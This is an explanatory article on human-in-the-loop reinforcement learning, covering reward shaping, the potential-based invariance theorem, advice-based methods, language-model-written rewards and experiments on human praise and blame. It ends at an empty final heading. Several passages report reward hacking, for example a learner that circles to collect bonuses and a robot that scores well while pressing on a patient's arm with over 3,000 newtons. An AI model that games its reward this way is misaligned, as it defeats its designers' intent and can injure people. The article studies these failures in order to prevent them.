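# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning: teaching agents through reward shaping and imitation

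## What it means to put a person in the learning loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have used the method to train game players, robots and language models. Training is often slow because a program that starts from nothing may need an enormous number of attempts. People also often choose the reward badly. Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is the family of methods in which a person helps while the program trains, for instance by praising it, showing it what to do or briefly taking over the controls.

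### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states the learner can be in, and A is the set of actions it can take. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the reward for that action, called the task reward because it defines the task. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything about the past that affects the future.

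A policy π is the learner's rule for acting: π(s, a) is the probability of choosing a in s. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some moment onwards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The value Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s when the learner follows π. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return when it first takes action a and follows π after that. The advantage is the difference between them:

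Advπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses chess to explain value, action value, and advantage. The value is how good a position is for someone with a fixed way of playing, the action value is how good it is given a particular next move, and the advantage is how much better that move is than the player's usual play.

In a small example, four cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 4, with a goal just beyond cell 4. The learner starts in cell 1 and can move left or right (a move left from cell 1 leaves it where it is). Every move earns a reward of −1, except the move from cell 4 into the goal, which earns 100 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, a learner that always moves right has a value of 100 in cell 4, −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89 in cell 3, and so on back along the row. A learner that chooses each move by a coin flip does much worse.

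| Cell | Value, always right | Value, coin flip | Advantage of "right", coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 20.2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 79.1 | 27.0 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 89.0 | 41.9 | 18.6 |
| 4 | 100.0 | 68.3 | 31.7 |

For the learner that always moves right, the advantage of "right" is zero in every cell because it already makes that move. The advantage of the same action therefore shrinks as the learner improves.

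### Why learning from reward alone is slow

Many learners estimate action values from experience. In Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, each move updates one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Each update moves the estimate a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Suppose the row of cells had no step cost, so that the only reward was the 100 at the end, and every estimate started at zero. The learner would wander until it reached the goal by accident. That first success would change only the estimate for cell 4. The next would also change the estimate for cell 3, because the estimate for cell 4 would no longer be zero. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) works through a longer chain and finds the same pattern, with one more cell learned per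 successful run.

Reaching the goal at all can be the harder part. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes a chain of cells in which a wrong move ends the episode. A learner choosing moves at random would get through four cells once in 16 attempts, but through twenty about once in a million.

Changing the reward can help a great deal. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that penalizing the learner for each action makes such search problems tractable in cases where earlier work had found that they took exponential time. If all value estimates start at zero, a penalty of 1 per action makes every action the learner has tried look worse than the untried ones, so it tries those next. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares action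 gaps, the differences in value between the best action and the next best. A wider gap makes the best action easier to identify. In an example with a discount of 0.95, the gap was about 0.002 with a goal reward alone, 0.049 with a step penalty alone and 0.051 with both, the arrangement in the four-cell row.

Rewards can be sparse because few actions earn them or because they come late, and these two kinds of sparsity do not slow learning equally. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, solved a model in which a learner chases a target and earns a high reward only if it finishes close by. Learning time grew roughly as e^(d²/2)/d², where d is the learner's initial distance from the target in units of the target's effective width. By this formula, a learner that starts four widths away needs more than ten times as long as one that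 starts three widths away. The number of time steps before the reward did not affect this growth, and delay only added a later phase in which the learner straightened its path. The chain fits this result because each extra cell halves the share of action sequences that succeed. The model is simplified in that it gives every time step its own parameters, which Vastola and Rajan call unrealistic, and the slowdown became polynomial when the situations facing the learner varied widely. Still, it suggests that a teacher saves the most time by getting the learner near the reward.

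### Why rewards are hard to write down

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out that the exact measure of success is often sparse, giving 1 for success and 0 for anything else. A dense reward, which scores nearly every step, would speed up learning, so designers usually invent one as a substitute and adjust it until the results look right. Of 24 experts whom Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92% had arrived at their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same practice for all eight publications whose authors described their process.

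Booth and colleagues also watched 30 experts design a reward for a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The learner had to spend as many steps as possible free of hunger, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The experts chose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. In 53% of cases the reward failed to encode the task, because when food and water were far apart, the best policy under that reward was a bad policy for the task. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which made it best to stand at the water and drink forever. Most of the experts (83%) had scored each state by how good it was in itself. But a learner maximises the sum of rewards over time, so a mildly good state that it can occupy indefinitely may outweigh a very good one that it has to travel to. The experiment covered only one toy task, though one would expect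 more mistakes in a more complex task.

Better tools help somewhat. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. Six saw a running score of how well their reward agreed with an expert's choices between pairs of landings. Learners trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five practitioners who worked without the score. The groups were tiny, and results varied widely within them. Both groups found the tuning laborious, with an average of 44 adjustments in one and 50 in the other.

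Language models now write reward code too, and their rewards typically score far higher on benchmarks than those people write. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared several such systems and had two raters watch the resulting behaviour. On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on the reward it is given without doing what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that any written reward be treated only as an observation about what its designer wants, made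 with particular training situations in mind.

### Is all reinforcement learning human-in-the-loop?

If the reward comes from a person, then people are involved in every reinforcement learning system, including those that train with nobody watching. Taylor (2023) argues from this point in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*. Someone decides that the problem is worth solving, chooses the states, actions and reward, picks the algorithm, judges the trained policy fit for use and maintains it afterwards, although the textbook diagram shows only an agent and an environment. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), including Taylor, likewise call the field "fundamentally" human-in-the-loop. They divide the work into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and stress that poor evaluation results send people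 back to an earlier phase.

The argument is factually correct, and the reward-design studies show what goes wrong when people forget these facts. But it does not distinguish one method from another. People also choose the data and objective for every other kind of machine learning, as Taylor acknowledges. Automated reward design weakens the claim that a person must write the reward, though the systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* still start from a task description. Taylor also accepts that agents may one day find and learn tasks on their own.

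The term usually has a narrower sense, which Taylor treats as a separate step called "human-accelerated learning". In this step, a person supplies information to the learner before or during training. An engineer who writes a reward and does nothing more is in the loop only in the broad sense, while someone who watches the learner and presses a button marked "good" is in the loop in both senses. This is also the only step where Taylor finds a use for all five groups he considers, from machine learning specialists to laypeople. They can contribute different things. For example, a pilot can demonstrate how to fly a plane, and a layperson can say which of two flights looked better.

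### Kinds of guidance and where they enter

Najar and Chetouani sort teaching signals by whether the teacher has to carry out the task. Demonstrations require this, while evaluative feedback only requires the teacher to judge what the learner has just done, with a word, a button or a score. Comparisons are a form of evaluative feedback in which the teacher ranks two or more stretches of behaviour. *CueLearner* (2025) uses an intermediate form called relative feedback, in which the teacher indicates how an action should change without having to supply the correct one.

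In an intervention, the teacher takes over while the learner is acting and then hands back control. Prerecorded demonstrations leave the learner without guidance when it drifts into states the teacher never visited, and interventions address this weakness. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that takeovers affect where the data come from as well as which corrective actions the robot takes. In its own system, a second learning program decides when most takeovers happen, and human takeover remains as a safety backstop.

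Each kind of guidance can enter the learning process at more than one point.

| Guidance | Added to the task reward | In place of the task reward | Directly in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | The teacher's score is an extra reward | The teacher's score is the only reward | "Good" or "bad" is evidence about which action is right |
| Comparisons | A reward model supplies a bonus | A reward model supplies the whole reward | The learner fits its policy to the comparisons |
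| Demonstrations | A bonus for acting as the teacher did | A reward inferred from the teacher's behaviour | The learner copies the teacher's actions |
| Interventions | A penalty when the teacher steps in | A reward learned from when the teacher steps in | The teacher's corrections are actions to imitate |

A reward model is a learned function that predicts human judgements, and behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to copy a teacher's actions. The choice of column can matter as much as the choice of row. Suppose the learner in the four-cell row moves right from cell 2 and the teacher presses "good", which the program records as 5. If the program adds this to the task reward, the learner receives −1 + 5 = 4 for the move, and Q-learning will later pass part of the bonus back to cell 1. If the feedback replaces the task reward, the learner receives 5 for the move and no longer receives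 the 100 at the goal. If the feedback acts on the policy, "right" becomes more probable in cell 2 and no reward changes.

Engineers disagree about which column of the table is best, even for a single kind of guidance. Many robot systems imitate the teacher's corrections, but *BEE* (2026) describes others that treat the takeover as information about reward or value. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses takeovers as reference signals that steer policy updates, on the grounds that human corrections can be suboptimal and that partial imitation weakens their effect on the policy. Najar and Chetouani make finer distinctions than the table does, separating feedback that changes the learner's value estimates from feedback that changes its policy, and both from advice that affects only the current decision.

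Only the first column is reward shaping in the strict sense. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reserves the term for methods that train the learner on R + F but measure success by R alone. Here R is the task reward and F is the extra term. By this definition, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, is usually not shaping, because a reward model replaces the task reward.

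Strictly, reward shaping means adding an extra reward F to the task reward R, but many writers use "shaping" more broadly. Psychologists had long used the word for training an animal towards a target behaviour by any method. Najar and Chetouani follow this older sense and apply it to every way of incorporating advice into learning, so a method that leaves the reward unchanged can be called "policy shaping". The strict definition matters because a well-known theorem guarantees that adding rewards of a certain form leaves the best policies unchanged. The theorem doesn't apply when a teacher's judgement replaces the task reward, because the training signal then no longer contains the original goal.

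## When added rewards leave the goal unchanged

The best-known failure of reward shaping comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who trained a learner to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to their account, quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It was rewarded for part of each circle and not punished for the rest.

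The four-cell row, with its penalty of 1 per move and its reward of 100 at the goal, has the same weakness. Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1) and each step forward earns a bonus of 3. A step forward then earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back earns −1, so a step forward and back earns a net 1. Going straight to the goal from cell 1 earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. A learner that first steps forward and back ten times earns 116, and it can always earn more by delaying the goal further.

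Potentials fix this by subtracting as much reward for a step back as they add for the same step forward. A potential function Φ gives each state a number, and the added reward is the change in that number. If cells 1 to 4 have potentials −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal has potential 0, a step forward from one cell to the next still adds 3, but a step back now subtracts 3. Since the task reward for each of these steps is −1, a step forward and a step back total 2 − 4 = −2, the same as under the task reward alone. The straight run from cell 1 to the goal totals 106 with the potentials and 97 without them, and every other route from cell 1 to the goal gains the same 9.

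### The policy-invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in any Markov decision process. Their shaping reward for a move from state s to state s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ can be any function of the state. The theorem is that every policy that is optimal for the reward R + F is also optimal for R alone, and vice versa.

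The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one as the return does:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as do γ²Φ(s₂) and the other intermediate terms. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to every policy's return and doesn't change how the policies rank.

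The same sum applies from any later state. The action value Qπ(s, a) and the value Vπ(s) both fall by Φ(s), so the advantage does not change. Klassen points out that this holds for every policy, not only the best one, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

With discounting, a loop can earn a positive shaping reward on each lap, but looping forever earns no more in total than any other behaviour. For the same potentials and γ = 0.9, the step from cell 1 to cell 2 earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−6) + 9 = 3.6, and the step back earns −2.1, so each lap earns 3.6 − 0.9 × 2.1 = 1.71. A learner that loops forever collects 1.71 / (1 − 0.81) = 9 in total, and one that goes straight to the goal also collects 3.6 + 0.9 × 3.3 + 0.81 × 3 = 9. Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward.

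Multiplying the task reward by a positive number is also harmless. In the second half of the theorem, Ng and colleagues showed that any other change to the reward "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task. A bonus that is not a difference of potentials can still be harmless in a particular task. In the discounted row, the plain bonus of 3 per forward step is such a bonus, yet the learner still heads straight for the goal because the reward of 100 there outweighs anything it could collect by looping. If the goal's reward were 4, the same bonus would keep the learner moving back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever. A designer who uses potentials does not have to know which of these situations holds.

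Designers who know more about the task can change its rewards in more ways without changing the goal. Bahrpeyma describes a method for tasks that end after a fixed time. The program can add any bonus as long as it subtracts the full amount before the episode ends. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. Because different rewards can have the same optimal policies, rewards inferred from behaviour are ambiguous.

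### What the theorem requires

The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes over an endless run, but many tasks end. Suppose a pit lies beside the goal and falling into it also ends the episode. A potential based on distance to the goal would be high at the pit, so a learner that fell in would keep the added reward for getting close. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero, which cancels that reward on the last move. Bahrpeyma adds that a program that learns its potentials must impose this rule explicitly, because learning is not guaranteed to produce it.

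The other conditions concern potentials that change during training, as they would if a teacher kept revising them. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee survives such changes if the shaping reward uses the potential in force at each moment:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Here k counts the learner's steps. The arrival in s′ and the departure from it one step later both use version k + 1 of the potential, so the two terms cancel as before. Suppose the learner arrives in cell 2 while the cell's potential is −6, and the teacher then raises it to −2. If the program uses −6 for the arrival and −2 for the departure, the learner loses 4 points for visiting a cell that the teacher has just rated more highly.

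This bookkeeping is harder in modern systems because many learners built on neural networks store their past moves and train on them repeatedly, a practice known as experience replay. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of handling stored moves after the potential has changed. Updating only the arrival half of the formula breaks the cancellation, so the guarantee no longer holds. Recomputing both halves with the current potential gives a valid shaping reward at that moment, but the learner then faces a series of slightly different problems, and the theorem does not cover how well it copes with them. The guarantee is similarly limited when the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, because it then applies only to a larger process whose state includes those estimates.

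### Why a safe potential can still slow learning

Preserving the best policy is a separate matter from finding it sooner. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed exactly what a potential does to a Q-learner. Take one learner that receives the shaping reward and starts with action values Q₀(s, a). Take a second that receives only the task reward but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Give both the same first experience. The first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

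r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)

and the second in proportion to

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s)].

These are the same terms in a different order, so both tables change by the same amount, and by induction this holds for every later update. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, two learners that choose by comparing actions will behave alike. Nearly all the usual rules choose this way, including the greedy rule (take the action with the highest estimate) and its common variant that makes an occasional random move.

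For a learner that keeps a table, then, a potential is a first guess at the value of each state, and Wiewiora suggests that designers write the guess directly into the table. A good guess helps a great deal. If the potentials in the discounted row are the true optimal values of 70.2, 79.1, 89 and 100, every move to the right has a combined reward of exactly 0 and every move to the left has one between −21 and −8, so the learner can choose correctly by looking one move ahead. Nobody knows the true values in advance, but rough estimates are often available. For a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated each state's value as minus its distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

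Wiewiora warns that a potential that sets the initial estimates too low can bring back the exponentially long searches that Koenig and Simmons showed how to avoid. Bahrpeyma cautions against extending the equivalence to neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others. In one experiment with such networks, adding a constant to the potential measurably improved learning, although in the idealised theory the constant makes no difference.

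There is still little theory about how shaping affects learning speed. Bahrpeyma reports an early account by Laud and DeJong, based on the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward. When shaping makes that number small, learning time depends on a critical region of the task rather than the whole task. Designers can therefore aim to reduce the number, but an arbitrary potential won't necessarily do so.

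### Putting people's advice into this form

A potential rates states, so the easiest advice to convert is advice about states. An ordered list of subgoals is one example. Klassen describes a grid in which the learner must collect four flags in order and then reach the goal. The potential is

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. The 0.5 assumes that the learner is, on average, halfway to its next target. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and each flag raises it by 10. The state has to record which flags the learner has collected, or the potential would have nothing to count.

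In that experiment the designers wrote the list, but a teacher with no knowledge of reinforcement learning could write one too, because the program does the arithmetic and a mistaken or missing subgoal only slows learning. Potentials also work for subgoals that can be undone. If picking up a key earns a plain bonus, the learner can collect it repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up again, whereas a potential takes the bonus back at every drop. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) lists several other sources of potentials, including logical formulas supplied by users and recorded demonstrations.

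Much advice is about actions instead. A teacher who says "good" when the learner moves right is praising the move, and the praise will form a difference of potentials only if the teacher also scolds each move back by the matching amount. Experiments in which people train a simulated dog test whether teachers do anything of the kind. One way round the problem is to let the potential depend on the action as well as the state, so that

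F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

The shaped action values are then too low by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. The learner has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions, or it may rank them wrongly.

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 to convert any advice whatever into such a potential, and called the method dynamic potential-based advice. Let A(s, a) be the teacher's advice, for instance 1 for each recommended move and 0 for the rest. While the learner trains on the task, the program learns a second value function Φ in the same way, using −A as its reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average. Moving the terms around gives

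γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a).

The left side is the shaping reward, so the learner receives the advice exactly as the teacher gave it. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the optimal policy would still be preserved if Φ started at zero, because the learner would have nothing to add back.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in this argument. For a learner choosing an action at time t, the telescoping sum starts at t and leaves −Φₜ(s, a). The earlier proof used the starting potential Φ₀ throughout, which is right only for the first decision. By time t the potential has moved away from zero by different amounts for different actions, and a learner that ignores this may settle on the wrong policy. This can happen because the shaping reward in the settled formula equals the advice, so the method is again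 adding the unrestricted bonus that sent the bicycle round in circles.

A test on a two-by-two grid confirmed the proof. Learners earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and a deliberately bad adviser gave them 1 for every move away from it. Learners using dynamic potential-based advice never found the optimal policy, even when Behboudian and colleagues made them explore more, but learners that added the current potential back found it.

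The corrected method had a different fault. When the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected learners were slower than learners with no advice. Good advice drives Φ down for the recommended actions. The correction subtracts the full drop so far, but the shaping rewards the learner has already collected were based on earlier, smaller drops. So while Φ keeps falling, the recommended actions look worse than they are. The experiments used simple tasks, but the fault comes from the arithmetic and would appear in other tasks too.

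### Advice that acts on the choice of action

Behboudian and colleagues replaced the method with one that leaves the reward alone, which they call policy invariant explicit shaping. The learner estimates Q(s, a) from the task reward only. Separately, it estimates H(s, a), the total advice it would collect in the long run after taking action a. When it acts greedily, it picks the action with the highest value of

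Q(s, a) + ξH(s, a)

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0. Early on, the advice steers the learner through states it might not have reached by itself. By the end the advice has no influence, and the learner relies on the task reward alone. This is a form of policy shaping.

Learners using this method found the optimal policy in the small grid even with the bad adviser. With good advice, they beat unadvised learners on a 20 × 20 grid and on a task where a cart balances a pole. The guarantee is simpler than the one for potentials. Any advice becomes harmless once the learner stops using it, provided the learner keeps exploring for long enough afterwards. Until then, the advice can harm learning, and how much depends on how fast ξ falls.

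The speed at which advice fades is hard to choose without already knowing how good the advice is. In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues got their best results by fading good advice over 50 episodes and bad advice over 5. Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, call this a defect and let the learner decide during training whether to follow the advice or its own estimates. It chooses one at the start of each episode and compares the returns.

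Simply comparing the returns from the advice and from the learner's own policy goes wrong because the learner is still improving. Mediocre advice beats a beginner, so a learner that always picks whichever has earned more so far may keep following the advice and never practise enough to overtake it. The simplest proposed remedy chooses between the two by coin toss at each episode until the advice's average return falls below that of the learner's own policy, and then drops the advice for good. It never drops the learner's own policy. Satsangi and Behboudian acknowledge that a run of bad luck can cause good advice to be dropped. They also offer two versions with confidence bounds, which are faster but assume that the expected return never falls with practice. In tests ranging from a small navigation task to the video game Pong, the methods used good advice to learn faster and recovered from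 bad advice.

### Rewards and potentials from language and vision models

When language models write shaping rewards that lack the potential form, the rewards can fail in the same way as the one in the bicycle example. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Claude Haiku to write reward code for small grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the learner had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One program added 0.02 for every step forward, so the learner walked in circles collecting it and succeeded only about 5% of the time. The model's other rewards varied widely in quality.

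Wang and colleagues then tried a repair loop. After a short training run, a diagnostic program reported problems such as high reward with low success, and the language model revised its code up to three times. These are the average success rates over ten training runs.

| Puzzle | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door (8 × 8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
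| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in a lava field | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping rescued performance on the two key puzzles but did worse than no shaping on the last two. The value of the repair loop is also less clear than the table suggests, because the model saw a list of common mistakes when revising but not on its first attempt. When Wang and colleagues gave both versions the same instructions and tried three language models on two puzzles, none of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the repair loop's apparent benefit may come from telling the model about reward flooding in advance.

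Müller and Kudenko keep the potential form but derive the potential from the outputs of a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. Given two pictures of a simulated robot at work and a short description of the goal, the model picks the picture closer to the goal. A neural network learns a score that agrees with these choices. The program maps the score to the range from 0 to 0.9 and uses it as the potential. Because this maximum is below the goal reward of 1, reaching the goal still gives a positive reward on the final step. Whenever the network changes, the program recomputes the shaping rewards of all stored moves.

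The judgements were poor. On seven tasks, the models picked the right picture between 48% and 75% of the time, while always naming the same side would have scored 49.5%. One model chose the second picture at least 80% of the time. Even so, learners with these potentials did better on every task than learners with only the goal reward, though the gain was slight on the two tasks where the judgements were no better than chance. On a button-pressing task where the judgements were 59% accurate, they even learned faster than with a detailed reward written by people.

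In the same study, Müller and Kudenko tested the value of the potential form directly by comparing their method with an earlier one that adds the learned score itself to the goal reward. The two did about equally well at opening a window and a microwave. In three other tasks, adding the score directly interfered with learning, and some learners settled on inferior policies. To see how much error a potential can tolerate, they also replaced the vision model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. With every answer wrong, learners started slowly but still learned to open the door, and clear gains appeared once 60% of the answers were right. The tasks were simulated, with five runs in most conditions, but the results fit the theorem's prediction that errors in a potential slow learning, whereas errors in a reward can change what the learner ends up doing.

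In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) aim to extend the guarantee to learners that follow a language model's plan. The model breaks a task into subgoals and rates the learner's progress on the current one, and the rating serves as the potential. In a task with three states, the best policy stayed the same under four different potentials, including one with values up to 20 times the task reward. Hounwanou and colleagues do not claim that the method speeds up learning. On 20 grid tasks, the model's plans covered only 55% of the correct subgoals and contained about five unnecessary ones each.

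The claimed guarantee does not cover a change from one subgoal to the next. The shaping reward for a move, γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), uses the old subgoal g for both states, but the next move starts from Φ(s′, g′), where g′ is the new subgoal, so the terms no longer cancel. When a learner completes a subgoal, the potential is typically at its full value under g and near zero under g′, so the learner keeps a bonus for every subgoal it completes, including unnecessary ones. Using g′ for the state the learner arrives in would fix this, as in Devlin and Kudenko's formula. The three-state check could not reveal the problem because no subgoal changed in it. The check also did not set the final state's potential to zero. With every potential set to 1, the best value from the start fell from 0.90 to 0.71, whereas changing only the final state's potential to zero would have given −0.10.

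*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gives up the guarantee. It trains language models to carry out long tasks in two text-based worlds, one of household chores and one of school science experiments. A second, frozen model estimates the learner's progress by matching its situation to a point on an ordered list of milestones, which the program builds from the task description and one successful expert run. In tests of several models in this second role, they picked the more advanced of two situations 93% of the time on average and the correct milestone 75% of the time.

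The learner in this system compares the returns of several attempts at the same task and reinforces the steps that did better than average. It has no table of values that a potential could initialize. If the shaping rewards telescope fully, a step's return keeps only the ratings at that step and at the end of the attempt, so it does not reflect when the progress came. Zhao and colleagues therefore discount future rewards by γρ, with ρ below 1, while the shaping reward still uses γ. The ratings in between then no longer cancel, and a step's return is higher if good progress follows soon after it.

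Success rates rose by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points over training on the final outcome alone, with gains in all six combinations of learner and world. The largest gain was on the science tasks, where one learner improved from 66.4% to 74.7%. The main comparison does not separate the benefit of the progress ratings from the benefit of letting them count in full, so it is unclear how much Zhao and colleagues gained by abandoning invariance. Abandoning it also introduced a risk that potentials normally prevent, because a learner rewarded for early progress may come to favour quick progress over finishing the task.

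## What people mean by praise and blame

Adding a teacher's praise to the task reward is safe only if blame for the opposite moves cancels it out. Whether people give feedback like that depends on what they mean by it. "Good" can mean at least three things: a reward for the learner to collect, a label that marks the action as correct, or a comparison in which the action was better than what the learner usually does.

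Suppose a dog can get from the garden gate to the house by three routes: across a flower bed, the long way round the lawn, or along a short path. The owner wants it to use the path, but so far it has always crossed the flower bed. One day it goes round the lawn, and the owner says "good". What the dog learns depends on how it interprets the praise.

| Reading of "good" | Lesson for the dog | Meaning of silence later on |
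|---|---|---|
| Reward | Go round the lawn as often as possible, returning to the gate to do it again | This route no longer pays |
| Label | Going round the lawn is correct, so keep doing it | Unclear |
| Comparison | The lawn is better than the flower bed, and another route may be better still | The dog did about as well as usual |

The comparison reading corresponds to the advantage. If the flower bed is worth 2, the lawn 6 and the path 10, taking the lawn has an advantage of about +4 for a dog that nearly always crosses the flower bed. The advantage falls to 0 once the lawn becomes the dog's habit, and to −4 once the dog has learned to use the path. An owner who gave strict labels would say "bad" every time the dog took the lawn, since only the path is correct.

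Treating praise and blame as rewards also requires a number for each word. *Learning Something from Nothing* points out that these numbers are arbitrary, since "good" could count as 3 or as 17 if "ok" counts as 1. For a learner that adds up rewards, the choice can change which behaviour earns the most reward. A learner that treats the words as labels may need to know only whether each one is positive or negative.

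### A dog that could profit from walking in circles

If a task has only one decision, a learner that collects rewards and a learner that follows labels behave the same way. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, therefore designed a task with several steps. Their reward-maximising learner treats feedback as its reward and ranks actions by expected return. Their "action-feedback" learner ranks each action only by the feedback for that action. The two can behave differently when the feedback contains a loop that earns a net reward, like the one that kept the bicycle circling.

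The task takes place on a three-by-three grid of tiles. A simulated dog starts at the bottom left and has to reach a house at the top right by walking up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are a garden it must avoid. If a teacher praises every correct step and every step out of the garden, and scolds every other step, the dog could walk up, up and right along the path, then down, down and left through the garden to where it began. It would receive praise four times and scolding twice. If praise counts as 0.5 and scolding as −0.5, each lap earns 1, so the dog gains reward by delaying its arrival at the house.

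In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each watched 24 different dogs make one move each, which covered every possible move on the grid. After each move, they set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). For 36 of the 39, the ratings for the six moves of the loop added up to a positive number, and the average total was +1.20. Rewards based on a potential would add up to zero around the loop, so the two punishments would have to total as much as the four rewards, but most people made their rewards at least as large as their punishments. About nine in ten also said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so they did not think the dogs were indifferent to future rewards.

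Ho and colleagues then grouped the participants by their whole pattern of feedback. One group of 17 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the label reading predicts. A second group of 17 rewarded any move onto a path tile, including moves away from the house, and punished any move into the garden, which neither model predicted. Ho and colleagues call this "state training". The dog can exploit it even more easily, by walking back and forth along the path and collecting praise in both directions. A simple misunderstanding doesn't explain this feedback, since 12 of these 17 had mentioned getting to the house when they described the task beforehand. The remaining five participants had little in common, and one was the only participant whose feedback fitted the reward-maximising model.

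Judging isolated moves by 24 unfamiliar learners is an unusual way to teach, so in the second experiment 37 people each taught a single dog over eight "game days". They expected a bonus based on how well it later did alone, but the dog was following a script. It improved over the first five days, walked perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and walked the loop on the eighth. The loop still earned a net reward from 24 of the 37 people, with an average of +0.67. Rewards for correct steps had shrunk since the third day but were still positive.

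### When the learner exploits the feedback

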